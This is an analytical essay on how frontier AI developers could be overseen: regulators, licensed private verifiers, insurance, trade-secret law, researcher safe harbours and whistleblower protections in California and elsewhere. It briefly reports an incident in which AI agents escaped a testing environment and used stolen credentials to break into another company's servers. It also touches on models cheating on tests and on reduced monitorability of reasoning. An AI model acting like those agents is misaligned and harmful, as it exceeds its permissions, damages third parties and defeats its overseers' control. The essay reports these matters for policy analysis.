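Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a limited release to learn about risks. It resembles the first stage of their scheme, except that the company made the choice they would give to the regulator.

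The scheme depends on being able to withdraw a system. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. When a release is irreversible, the regulator in the theoretical model has to allow or forbid it entirely at the start. A trial among users would also miss harm from systems that a company uses only internally.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a lighter form of regulation, making developers pay for actual damage, works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides disagree little about risk, and courts can enforce payment. Developers' greater knowledge is therefore a weak reason on its own to require approval before release. The case for requiring approval is much stronger when the two sides disagree about risk, when a court could not trace the damage to its source, or when the damage would exceed what the company could pay.

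### What tobacco and oil companies knew

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue for verification by citing two industries that hid what they knew. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill. Bommasani and colleagues accept the developers' main premise that frontier laboratories know the most about their models' capabilities and risks. They conclude that lawmakers should draw on that knowledge and have someone independent check the companies' claims, an approach they call "trust but verify".

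Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they publicly stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first American warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", after the companies had lobbied against anything stronger. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that requiring companies to publish more would not be enough, because companies can distort the evidence even when it is available. They think that independent assessment of the energy companies' findings could have helped governments act sooner.

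They also say that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. The cases show that companies with private knowledge of a danger sometimes conceal it, but not how often, because the cases were chosen as examples of concealment. Bommasani and colleagues give shorter accounts of pesticides, building codes and seat belts, where they think regulation supported both innovation and public trust.

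In one respect, the case for oversight is stronger for AI than for tobacco or oil, because outsiders would be less likely to discover a danger that an AI developer concealed. Researchers outside the tobacco companies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and academic climate projections agreed with the oil companies' own. Those researchers could study smokers and the atmosphere without anyone's permission, but nobody can study an unreleased AI model without the developer's consent or a law that compels access.

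### A regulator who cannot read the reports

Defenders of developer-defined practice can reasonably reply that a regulator gains little from a test record it cannot interpret. It may not notice that the developer used a weak harness, or that a model succeeded through a shortcut. A company could also satisfy a demand for information by sending far more than the agency's staff could read. *The Regulation and Self-Regulation of a Complex Industry* (McCarty, 2017) models an agency that finds expertise costly and relies on the industry for it. In the model, the outcome moves towards what the industry wants as the subject becomes more complex. Oversight without expertise could therefore give official approval to decisions the companies have made themselves.

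The worked example shows when this reply succeeds. Suppose the regulator receives an exact, verified result but misreads it, with a typical error of 0.1. If it acts on its reading, its average loss is about 0.01, roughly the same as if it let a developer with a gap of 0.1 decide, so the verified test has not helped. But if the gap is 0.4, letting the developer decide produces an average loss of 0.117, more than ten times the loss from the regulator's own decision. Oversight is worth having when the regulator's mistakes are smaller than the developer's bias, and nobody has measured either for a real regulator and developer.

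A regulator can reduce its mistakes by asking simpler questions. Deciding whether a filter held up against a hired team of attackers takes less skill than estimating a model's overall risk, and even the test with only two bands does far better than a strongly biased developer. Regulators can also gain skill by hiring and by practicing reading reports.

Reports that nobody understands when they arrive still have some value, because they record what a company knew and when. Lawsuits eventually exposed what the tobacco companies knew, and in 1998 the four largest agreed to a settlement estimated to cost $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. By then, more than three decades after the first warning label, the evidence could help recover money but not prevent the illnesses.

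## The case for licensed private overseers

A government agency may be unable to interpret a developer's test records, and a developer has too much at stake to judge its own model. Some scholars conclude that neither should do the checking. They want the state to license private organisations that know enough to test a frontier model and do not profit from its release.

In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman distinguish two deficits that people often conflate. Government has a technical deficit because it has little access to companies' proprietary knowledge, so it struggles to turn a public demand such as "make AI safe" into workable requirements. Self-regulation has a democratic deficit because private companies decide which risks everyone else must accept. Private organisations could supply the technical knowledge, but only government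 can supply the public authority. Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private oversight, so the essay is partly advocacy.

A private overseer can be useful even if it knows less than the developer and is less independent than a government. In the earlier invented example, a developer with a gap of 0.4 produced an average loss of 0.117 when it decided for itself. If the decision went instead to an overseer that leaned towards its client by only 0.1 and typically misread the risk by 0.1, the average loss would be about 0.02. A regulator deciding alone would do better only if its typical error were below about 0.14. The case for overseers therefore depends on their being much less biased than developers and somewhat better informed than officials.

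### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield developed the proposal, called regulatory markets, with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The state sets the outcome it wants, such as a limit on how much a model may help a novice make a biological weapon, but does not prescribe the test. Private organisations then apply for licences, each submitting a plan to verify that outcome. The state licenses several of them so that they have to compete.

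Each developer must buy oversight from a licensed organisation, which designs and runs the tests. The state supervises the overseers and can withdraw a licence if an overseer's plan turns out to be misleading, the overseer loses its independence, or new technology makes its methods obsolete. Advocates expect competition, which a single agency would not face, to keep the methods current, since an overseer with a cheaper or more accurate test should win clients.

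Fathom calls the overseers independent verification organisations, or IVOs, and its version relies more on incentives than on compulsion. A developer that submits to an IVO would have a stronger defence if someone harmed by its model sued. Under a bill in Ohio, for instance, courts would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. Insurers could charge verified developers less, and governments could refuse to buy from unverified ones. A country without the capacity to regulate AI could admit only models that an IVO in a trusted country had verified.

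Hadfield and Freedman support the model with precedents. After the crash of 1929, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission but let stock exchanges regulate themselves under its supervision. A private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), now regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the same Commission. ICANN, also private, manages internet names under authority that the US government delegated to it. These cases show that a state can delegate technical work and keep control. They are weaker evidence for competition between regulators, because FINRA and ICANN face little of it, and a brokerage firm that dislikes FINRA cannot switch to a more lenient equivalent.

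### What California enacted

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws on private oversight of AI. SB 813 began as something close to Fathom's proposal. The March 2025 draft gave developers immunity from lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025) records that by May legislators had replaced immunity with a presumption of reasonable care that a court could overturn. The bill's digests, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), show that certifiers then needed the state Attorney General's approval. Each had to submit a plan covering cyberattacks, weapons, malign persuasion and loss of control over models, and could decertify a model that fell short. A later draft gave the work to a new state commission instead.

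The legislature dropped the commission, the certificates and the presumption. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, the state's Government Operations Agency designates auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk as IVOs. The agency must publish the criteria and a procedure for suspending or terminating a designation. An IVO may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

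AB 1405 regulates AI auditing more broadly. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists the main duties. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on audits where they have a conflict of interest, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its own internal safety standards. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

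Neither law creates a regulatory market, because the state sets no outcome that models must achieve, and developers can decline to take part. The agency must state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. An IVO's annual report to the state covers its methods, governance and funding, but need not include its findings about any model. However, the laws create a supply of approved overseers that a later law could require developers to use.

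Newsom moved in that direction within days. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) set earlier deadlines for the IVO criteria, now due May 1, 2027, and the register, now due December 1, 2027. He also asked for advice on requiring large developers to let IVOs work inside their laboratories. The recommendations appeared in November 2026, with Hadfield among the four outside experts. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

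| | Regulatory markets | Fathom's IVOs | SB 813 and AB 1405 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the required outcome? | State | State | Nobody | State sets baseline standards |
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No, but they gain if they do | No | Yes |
| Who chooses the overseer? | Developer | Developer | Developer | Possibly the state |
| Can the state remove an overseer? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

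Under SB 53, California's existing law on frontier developers, companies design and carry out their own risk management, and government bodies have powers to verify their claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). A regulatory market would also take the choice of test away from the company.

### Where overseers would get their knowledge

A private overseer starts with the same information gap as a government agency. It can pay higher salaries than most agencies, so it may more easily hire people who have trained and tested frontier models. These people would bring tacit knowledge, but they would also have friends at their former employers and perhaps own shares in them. AB 1405 addresses part of this problem by barring an auditor from assigning anyone who, in the previous twelve months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. A tester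 who left OpenAI could therefore audit Anthropic immediately, but would have to wait a year to audit her old team's work.

The rule on auditors going to work for companies they audit became weaker. A 2025 draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor who hopes to join the company soon after the audit still has a reason to please it.

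Overseers can also learn by working for several developers. An evaluator who has seen three companies' models cheat on the same kind of test will recognise the pattern in a fourth, while each company knows mainly its own failures. Charnock and colleagues reported this transfer of know-how between competitors as an objection to deeper access. A confidentiality agreement can protect a company's documents, but evaluators will still remember what they learned about testing. Some transfer is unavoidable with good overseers, and for safety methods it may be a benefit.

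The overseer still needs to see the model. If the law makes certification compulsory, the overseer can refuse to certify until it gets the access it needs. Under a voluntary scheme the developer can forgo certification instead, and SB 813 gives an IVO no right of access. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that under the November recommendations, licensed IVOs would have sufficient access to models and would give state regulators their findings unredacted. The state would then learn from every audit, as the overseers do.

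### Shopping for a lenient overseer

If developers choose and pay their overseers, an overseer that fails too many models may lose its clients to one that fails fewer. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls this a key design flaw. The essay describes SB 813 as a failed bill that would have shielded developers from lawsuits. The version that passed has no such shield, but developers still choose and pay the independent verification organisation (IVO). LawAI sees the same weakness in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers retain licensed IVOs.

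Defenders reply that a lenient overseer also risks losing its licence. Whether that risk deters leniency depends on how often the state catches it. Suppose an overseer could earn an extra $5 million a year by being lenient, and its licence is worth $40 million in future profits. Leniency pays unless the state has more than a one-in-eight chance of catching it each year. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, winning one more client could be worth far more than that $5 million. If the extra profit were $20 million a year, the chance of being caught would have to be more than one in two.

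SB 813's ban on tying payment to results removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings, but a client that dislikes a finding can still hire someone else next time. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Even an evaluator that charged nothing would face this pressure if it needed the company's permission to continue.

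The November recommendations suggest that the state consider assigning overseers to developers. This would prevent developers from shopping for lenient overseers more reliably than any rule about fees, because an overseer's next assignment would not depend on how harsh its reports were, as long as the state did not favour lenient ones. But it would also weaken the competition for clients that was supposed to improve the tests. The state would have to reward better methods itself by giving more work to the overseers that use them, so it would need to be able to tell which methods are better.

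### How the state would judge the overseers

Assigning and licensing overseers both raise again the problem the proposal was meant to solve. A state that cannot judge a model may also be unable to judge an organisation that claims to have tested one, and its officials could miss a weak harness in an overseer's test as easily as in a developer's.

The state can compare overseers more easily than it can test models. It could send two overseers to test the same model without telling either what the other found, and investigate when they disagreed. It could also give all of them a model with a planted dangerous ability and count how many discovered it. Officials would need to know only that the ability was there, not how to find it. They would need help building the test model, perhaps from a university that retrained an open-weight one. Two overseers could still miss the same thing because they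 had learned the same habits at the same companies, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Such tests would take staff and money. The Government Operations Agency estimated that running an earlier version of the AB 1405 scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The estimate covered enrolling auditors and handling complaints about them, but not retesting their work.

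Having few overseers makes each one easier to supervise but harder to replace, which also weakens the threat to withdraw a licence. With only two, removing one would leave every frontier developer dependent on the other, and the state might tolerate poor work to avoid that. Connecticut's pilot scheme, which LawAI describes, allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five IVOs.

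### Requiring insurance instead

LawAI proposes that the law require AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger has to pay the resulting claims, whereas an overseer that approves a dangerous model loses money only if someone catches and punishes its mistake. A developer can still shop for a cheap policy, but an insurer that sells cheap policies to dangerous developers should lose money on them, provided the law also requires it to hold enough capital to pay claims.

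Insurers would face the same information gap. Suppose one developer's models cause $10 million of damage in an average year and another's cause $50 million, but an insurer cannot tell which is which. Ignoring its own costs, it has to charge each developer $30 million. If insurance were voluntary, the safer developer might drop its cover, leaving the insurer with only the more dangerous one. A legal requirement prevents this, but both developers still pay the same premium, so neither can lower its premium by being more careful. To set premiums that reward safety, the insurer would have to find out what the developers know. It could make access a condition of cover, but it would have to find people able to use that access in the same small pool as the IVOs and the government.

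Insurers set premiums for cars and houses using long records of accidents, but frontier AI has a short record and no past catastrophe to help them estimate the risk of one. Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers also cannot price AI risk without clear liability standards, which only government can supply. If a court cannot trace an attack to a particular model, the insurer pays nothing, so it has no reason to worry about such attacks.

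Insurance works least well for the largest harms. Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm to the public is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected cost is $1 million, so it would have little reason to spend more than that a year to remove the danger. Raising the limit would help only if some insurer could afford to pay the larger claims.

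The two proposals could work together for harms small enough to insure. An insurer could choose and pay the IVO, and it would want a strict one because it would bear the cost of any danger the IVO missed. For harms too large to insure, someone without a commercial interest in the overseer's findings would still have to choose the overseer.

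## The case that secrecy is made by law and contract

Regulators, private overseers and insurers would all need information that developers now keep to themselves. Many critics of the industry think much of this gap exists because developers choose to withhold facts and access. If so, a company cannot fairly argue that outsiders know too little to set safety rules, since it withheld much of what they lack.

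Trade-secret law lets a company stop others from taking its secrets, but does not require the company to keep them. Contracts extend that power to people who use its models or work on them. How much of the information gap a government could close therefore depends on how far it can compel disclosure and protect people who test models or speak out without permission.

### What counts as a trade secret

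Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has nearly the same test. No office examines or registers trade secrets, so a company can label any file a trade secret, and nobody checks the label until a dispute reaches court. The owner can sue a thief or someone who breaks a promise of confidentiality, but cannot sue a competitor who works out the same thing independently.

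A training recipe (the mixture of data, the order of the training stages and the settings for each) qualifies most easily as a trade secret. A competitor who had it could skip months of failed experiments, and even a list of the failures would save money. Data sources vary in how valuable they are as secrets. Competitors already assume that a developer trained on Wikipedia, so that fact is worth nothing to them, but the name of a specialist firm that sold the developer 50,000 worked chemistry problems could be worth a good deal.

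Test results are harder to classify. Suppose a developer finds that its new model helps novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure in 30 of 100 trials. That number would not help a competitor build a better model, but a competitor could use it in a sales pitch, so the developer might argue that keeping it secret has economic value. A court that accepted this argument would be treating almost any bad news as a trade secret. The developer has a stronger claim to secrecy for the test questions, because they cost money to write and lose their value once models have trained on them.

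An incident record usually combines an account of what happened, which is of little use to competitors, with technical details that may be very useful to them. Companies can separate the two. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to ensure outside groups could not view the company's intellectual property. METR still released a detailed report in late August, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

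### Telling a regulator and telling the public

A trade secret stays secret if a regulator sees it and keeps it confidential. The leading American case on compulsory submission is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To register a pesticide, Monsanto had to send the Environmental Protection Agency its health and safety data, which had cost more than $23 million to produce. A federal statute let the agency publish some of the data and use them when it considered competitors' applications. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without paying.

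The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property, so the government may owe compensation for destroying one. But it held that whether the government owed anything depended on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, and the government could owe Monsanto money for breaking that guarantee. After Congress changed the terms in 1978, Monsanto knew what might happen to its data, and the Court thought that submitting them in exchange for a registration "can hardly be called a taking".

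A government that wants test records from AI developers can therefore protect itself by stating in advance who will see them. The pesticide precedent fits AI imperfectly, because a pesticide maker gets a registration in return for its data, while an American developer needs no licence to release a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat ordinary raisin sales as a special benefit that the government could exchange for property. Compulsory publication also carries more legal risk than confidential reporting. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because it took the companies' trade secrets without compensation.

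Developers may also worry that documents they give to a federal agency will reach competitors through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, many courts applied it to commercial information only if release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

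A developer can thus give CAISI unpublished test results under a promise of confidentiality, with little risk that a competitor will obtain them by request. This protection also disadvantages the public, because an agency can now more easily withhold a result that would embarrass a developer but would not help its competitors.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the officials who enforce it to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. These duties cannot prevent hacking, so officials might still need to read the most sensitive files on the developer's premises.

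California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, but lets them redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must say what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

Suppose a framework commits a company to delaying release if a model completes more than a certain share of its biology tasks, and the company redacts the share. Readers would know that there is a limit, but not whether it is 10% or 90%. A competitor could do almost nothing with the number, so the company would have a weak trade-secret argument for redacting it. But the company decides first what it needs to redact, and the state would probably have to open an investigation to challenge that decision.

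New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Under the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, the public would have received a redacted safety protocol, while state officials could have read it with only the redactions that federal law required. Lawmakers later rewrote the bill to follow SB 53 more closely. The June 2025 version answered the trade-secret objection better than redaction alone, since officials with a duty of confidentiality do not compete with developers.

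### The fight over training data

California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including details such as where the data came from, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, but it does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). An illustrator might learn which dataset to check and for what period, but not whether a model had trained on one of her drawings.

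xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out the company's arguments. It says that the state is compelling it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and is discriminating against its viewpoint. It also says that disclosing its trade secrets would amount to destroying its property, and that the law is unconstitutionally vague.

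A federal district judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues, and the company appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In its brief, xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California replied that the law advances an important interest in transparency (Weld, 2026, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The court heard argument on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision by November 28. The appeal mainly concerns xAI's request for a temporary block, so the lawsuit could continue whichever side wins.

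The speech argument poses the greatest danger to safety rules. xAI wants the appeals court to apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The district judge used an intermediate test, and California wants a more lenient one that would give governments wide freedom to require factual disclosures. Legal experts who spoke to Transformer feared that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. One of them, Ben Rashkovich, works for an organisation that filed a brief against xAI. The property and vagueness arguments mainly threaten AB 2013 itself.

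For its property claim, xAI has to show that a high-level summary would destroy something valuable. This is difficult because a general summary gives little away, and a detailed one may reveal more than the law requires. The vagueness argument partly answers this difficulty, because a company cannot easily tell how general its summary can be without breaking the law. California has a similar problem, because a more detailed summary strengthens xAI's claim to compensation, while a vaguer one weakens the state's argument that the law helps consumers.

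In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) defend AB 2013. They compare the summary it requires to an ingredient label and stress that developers need not reveal source code or model weights. They note that food, drug and car manufacturers also resisted disclosure laws. They also cite the case of researchers who found child sexual abuse material in a widely used training dataset because they could look inside it. That example supports access to the data more than it supports AB 2013, since a developer unaware of the material would not have mentioned it in a summary.

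The EU requires more in some respects. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, and in July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for it. Developers give the size of their data in broad ranges, name the large public datasets they used, and describe their licensed, scraped and synthetic data. For scraped data, they list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

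The 10% rule is a compromise that reveals where most of the scraped text came from without giving competitors the whole list. Once a developer names a domain in Europe, that domain is no longer a secret in California either. As more summaries appear, companies will find it harder to argue that such facts are valuable because they are secret.

Training-data summaries are a modest gain for safety, though. AB 2013 and the EU template mostly serve copyright holders and consumers. A developer could complete either summary without explaining what a safety assessor would want to know, such as how much material on dangerous viruses it removed and how it tested the filter.

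### Permission to test

Outsiders can learn some of what a company does not publish by testing its released models, but the company can forbid the tests. In 2024 the terms of service for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited such research, according to a post by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues for the Knight First Amendment Institute. To find out whether a model will give harmful advice, a researcher has to ask for it, and the company may treat the request as misuse and suspend her account or take legal action. Losing the account may also end her unrelated research, so she has reason to respect the terms, though a criminal has none.

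Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments to researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. A legal safe harbour would protect the researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. To address the risk that criminals would claim to be researchers, they proposed that protection depend on researchers being able to justify their conduct afterwards. They added that independent reviewers could assess applications in advance or hear appeals against suspensions.

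After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Meta and Anthropic protected some security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Researchers can hardly rely on that protection, because the company can make this decision after reading their results.

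In 2024, researchers also asked for an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits people from getting around technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software. They wanted to test generative AI for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. The Librarian of Congress can grant such exemptions for three years at a time. Opponents called the request overbroad and premature. A Commerce Department agency supported it, citing academics who said the law had a "chilling effect" on their work.

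The Librarian refused the exemption. The Register of Copyrights found that the difficulties came from companies' control of their own online platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not solve them (Federal Register, 2024). On that finding, the companies had created the main obstacle and could remove it.

The decision did help researchers in one way. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Office does not consider it a breach of section 1201 to use jailbreak prompts, open a new account after a ban, or bypass rate limits. Researchers are still subject to the companies' terms and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. The deadline for proposing exemptions in the next round passed in August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201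 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), and that round will settle exemptions until October 2030.

Nobody has counted the studies that these rules prevented. Researchers' testimony makes it plausible that the rules deter research, but companies enforce their terms to varying degrees, and many people publish jailbreaks anyway. A safe harbour would also give researchers only black-box access to released models, so they would learn nothing about a model in training or internal use.

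### What employees may tell outsiders

Employees have the access and know-how that outside testers lack, so restrictions on what they can say matter more. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI's departure agreements contained a non-disparagement clause. Former staff who criticised the company or refused the clause could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned. A few days later, OpenAI said it would not enforce the clause.

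Weeks later, 13 current and former researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reports that they asked for, among other things, anonymous channels for raising concerns and a promise not to retaliate. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many AI risks were not yet regulated. A researcher who thought her company's tests were dangerously weak might have had no violation to report.

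The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 goes further and protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They do not have to show that the company broke a law.

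SB 53 also protects an employee's warning only if it goes to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over her or the power to investigate. It therefore would not protect an employee who, without permission, took a concern straight to a university, a newspaper or an outside evaluator such as METR.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

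That gap became important around the beginning of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on monitorability, people's ability to follow a model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. That summer, workers at several companies had discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni wrote a similar one inside OpenAI.

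On September 1, The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later the company fired all three.

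OpenAI says the researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described publicly. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and normally kept employment matters private. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

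The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings about monitorability.

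Balesni told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang said the company gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake, and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denied being The Information's source.

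The two sides agree that the three researchers communicated with an outside expert through an unapproved app. They disagree about whether confidential information changed hands and why OpenAI acted, and neither has published evidence that would settle these questions. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The Democrats also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

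SB 53 might help the researchers if they sued. An employee has to show that a protected warning contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Balesni's discussions with a board member and a senior executive might count as protected warnings, but his messages to Greenblatt probably would not.

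Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals left its staff unsure which conversations with evaluators could get them fired. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups, although he is not a neutral witness. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the researchers' letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, which asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Clear rules would put little burden on OpenAI and would not require it to release any secrets. The evaluators are restricted too. According to thezvi, agreements signed in November let OpenAI ask them to redact confidential information from their findings.

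### What secrecy protects

Companies have good reasons to want some of these restrictions. A developer has less reason to spend $300 million learning how to train a model if competitors can copy the method for free. Legal protection can also lead companies to share more. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court reasoned that without trade-secret law, inventors would hoard their knowledge and work only with a few people they trusted. Similarly, a developer would be less willing to give an evaluator access if it could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement.

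The investment argument is weaker when every developer has to disclose the same things. A company that is the only one to publish its failed tests may lose customers to competitors that hide theirs, but a rule that covers every developer removes most of that disadvantage. The investment argument is still a good reason not to require anyone to publish a full training recipe.

Security is a stronger reason for secrecy, especially when a document would help an attacker defeat a safeguard or a rival state build a comparable model. A company also needs to be able to discipline staff who leak such material, since it cannot let each employee decide which outsiders are trustworthy. Even Anthropic, which gave METR staff what it called employee-like access, told its employees not to share model architectures with them. These concerns justify limits on what becomes public and strict handling rules for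 the few people who see the rest, but they do not justify hiding from a regulator that a test took place or what it found.

Disclosure also would not give outsiders the developers' computing power or tacit knowledge. Even METR contracted Greenblatt to help it interpret the logs in the Hugging Face investigation.

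## Do developers know which evaluations are meaningful?

Both sides of the dispute over secrecy assume that developers know something worth keeping secret. For safety practice, the most valuable thing they could know is which test results to trust. Developers have publicly endorsed some tests, relied on others when releasing models, and sometimes published accounts of what went wrong. Outsiders can use this record to check part of the claim that developers know which results to trust.

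### Two coding benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems used to compare models. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark released in 2023, uses problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug or missing feature that someone reported and the project's programmers then resolved. The model receives the report and the original code and must write a fix. It succeeds if the fix passes automated tests that the model cannot see.

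Some of those checks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems. Three engineers reviewed each problem independently, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified. Developers across the industry began to report their scores on it. OpenAI also tracks this kind of ability under its safety framework, so the benchmark was relevant to safety as well as marketing.

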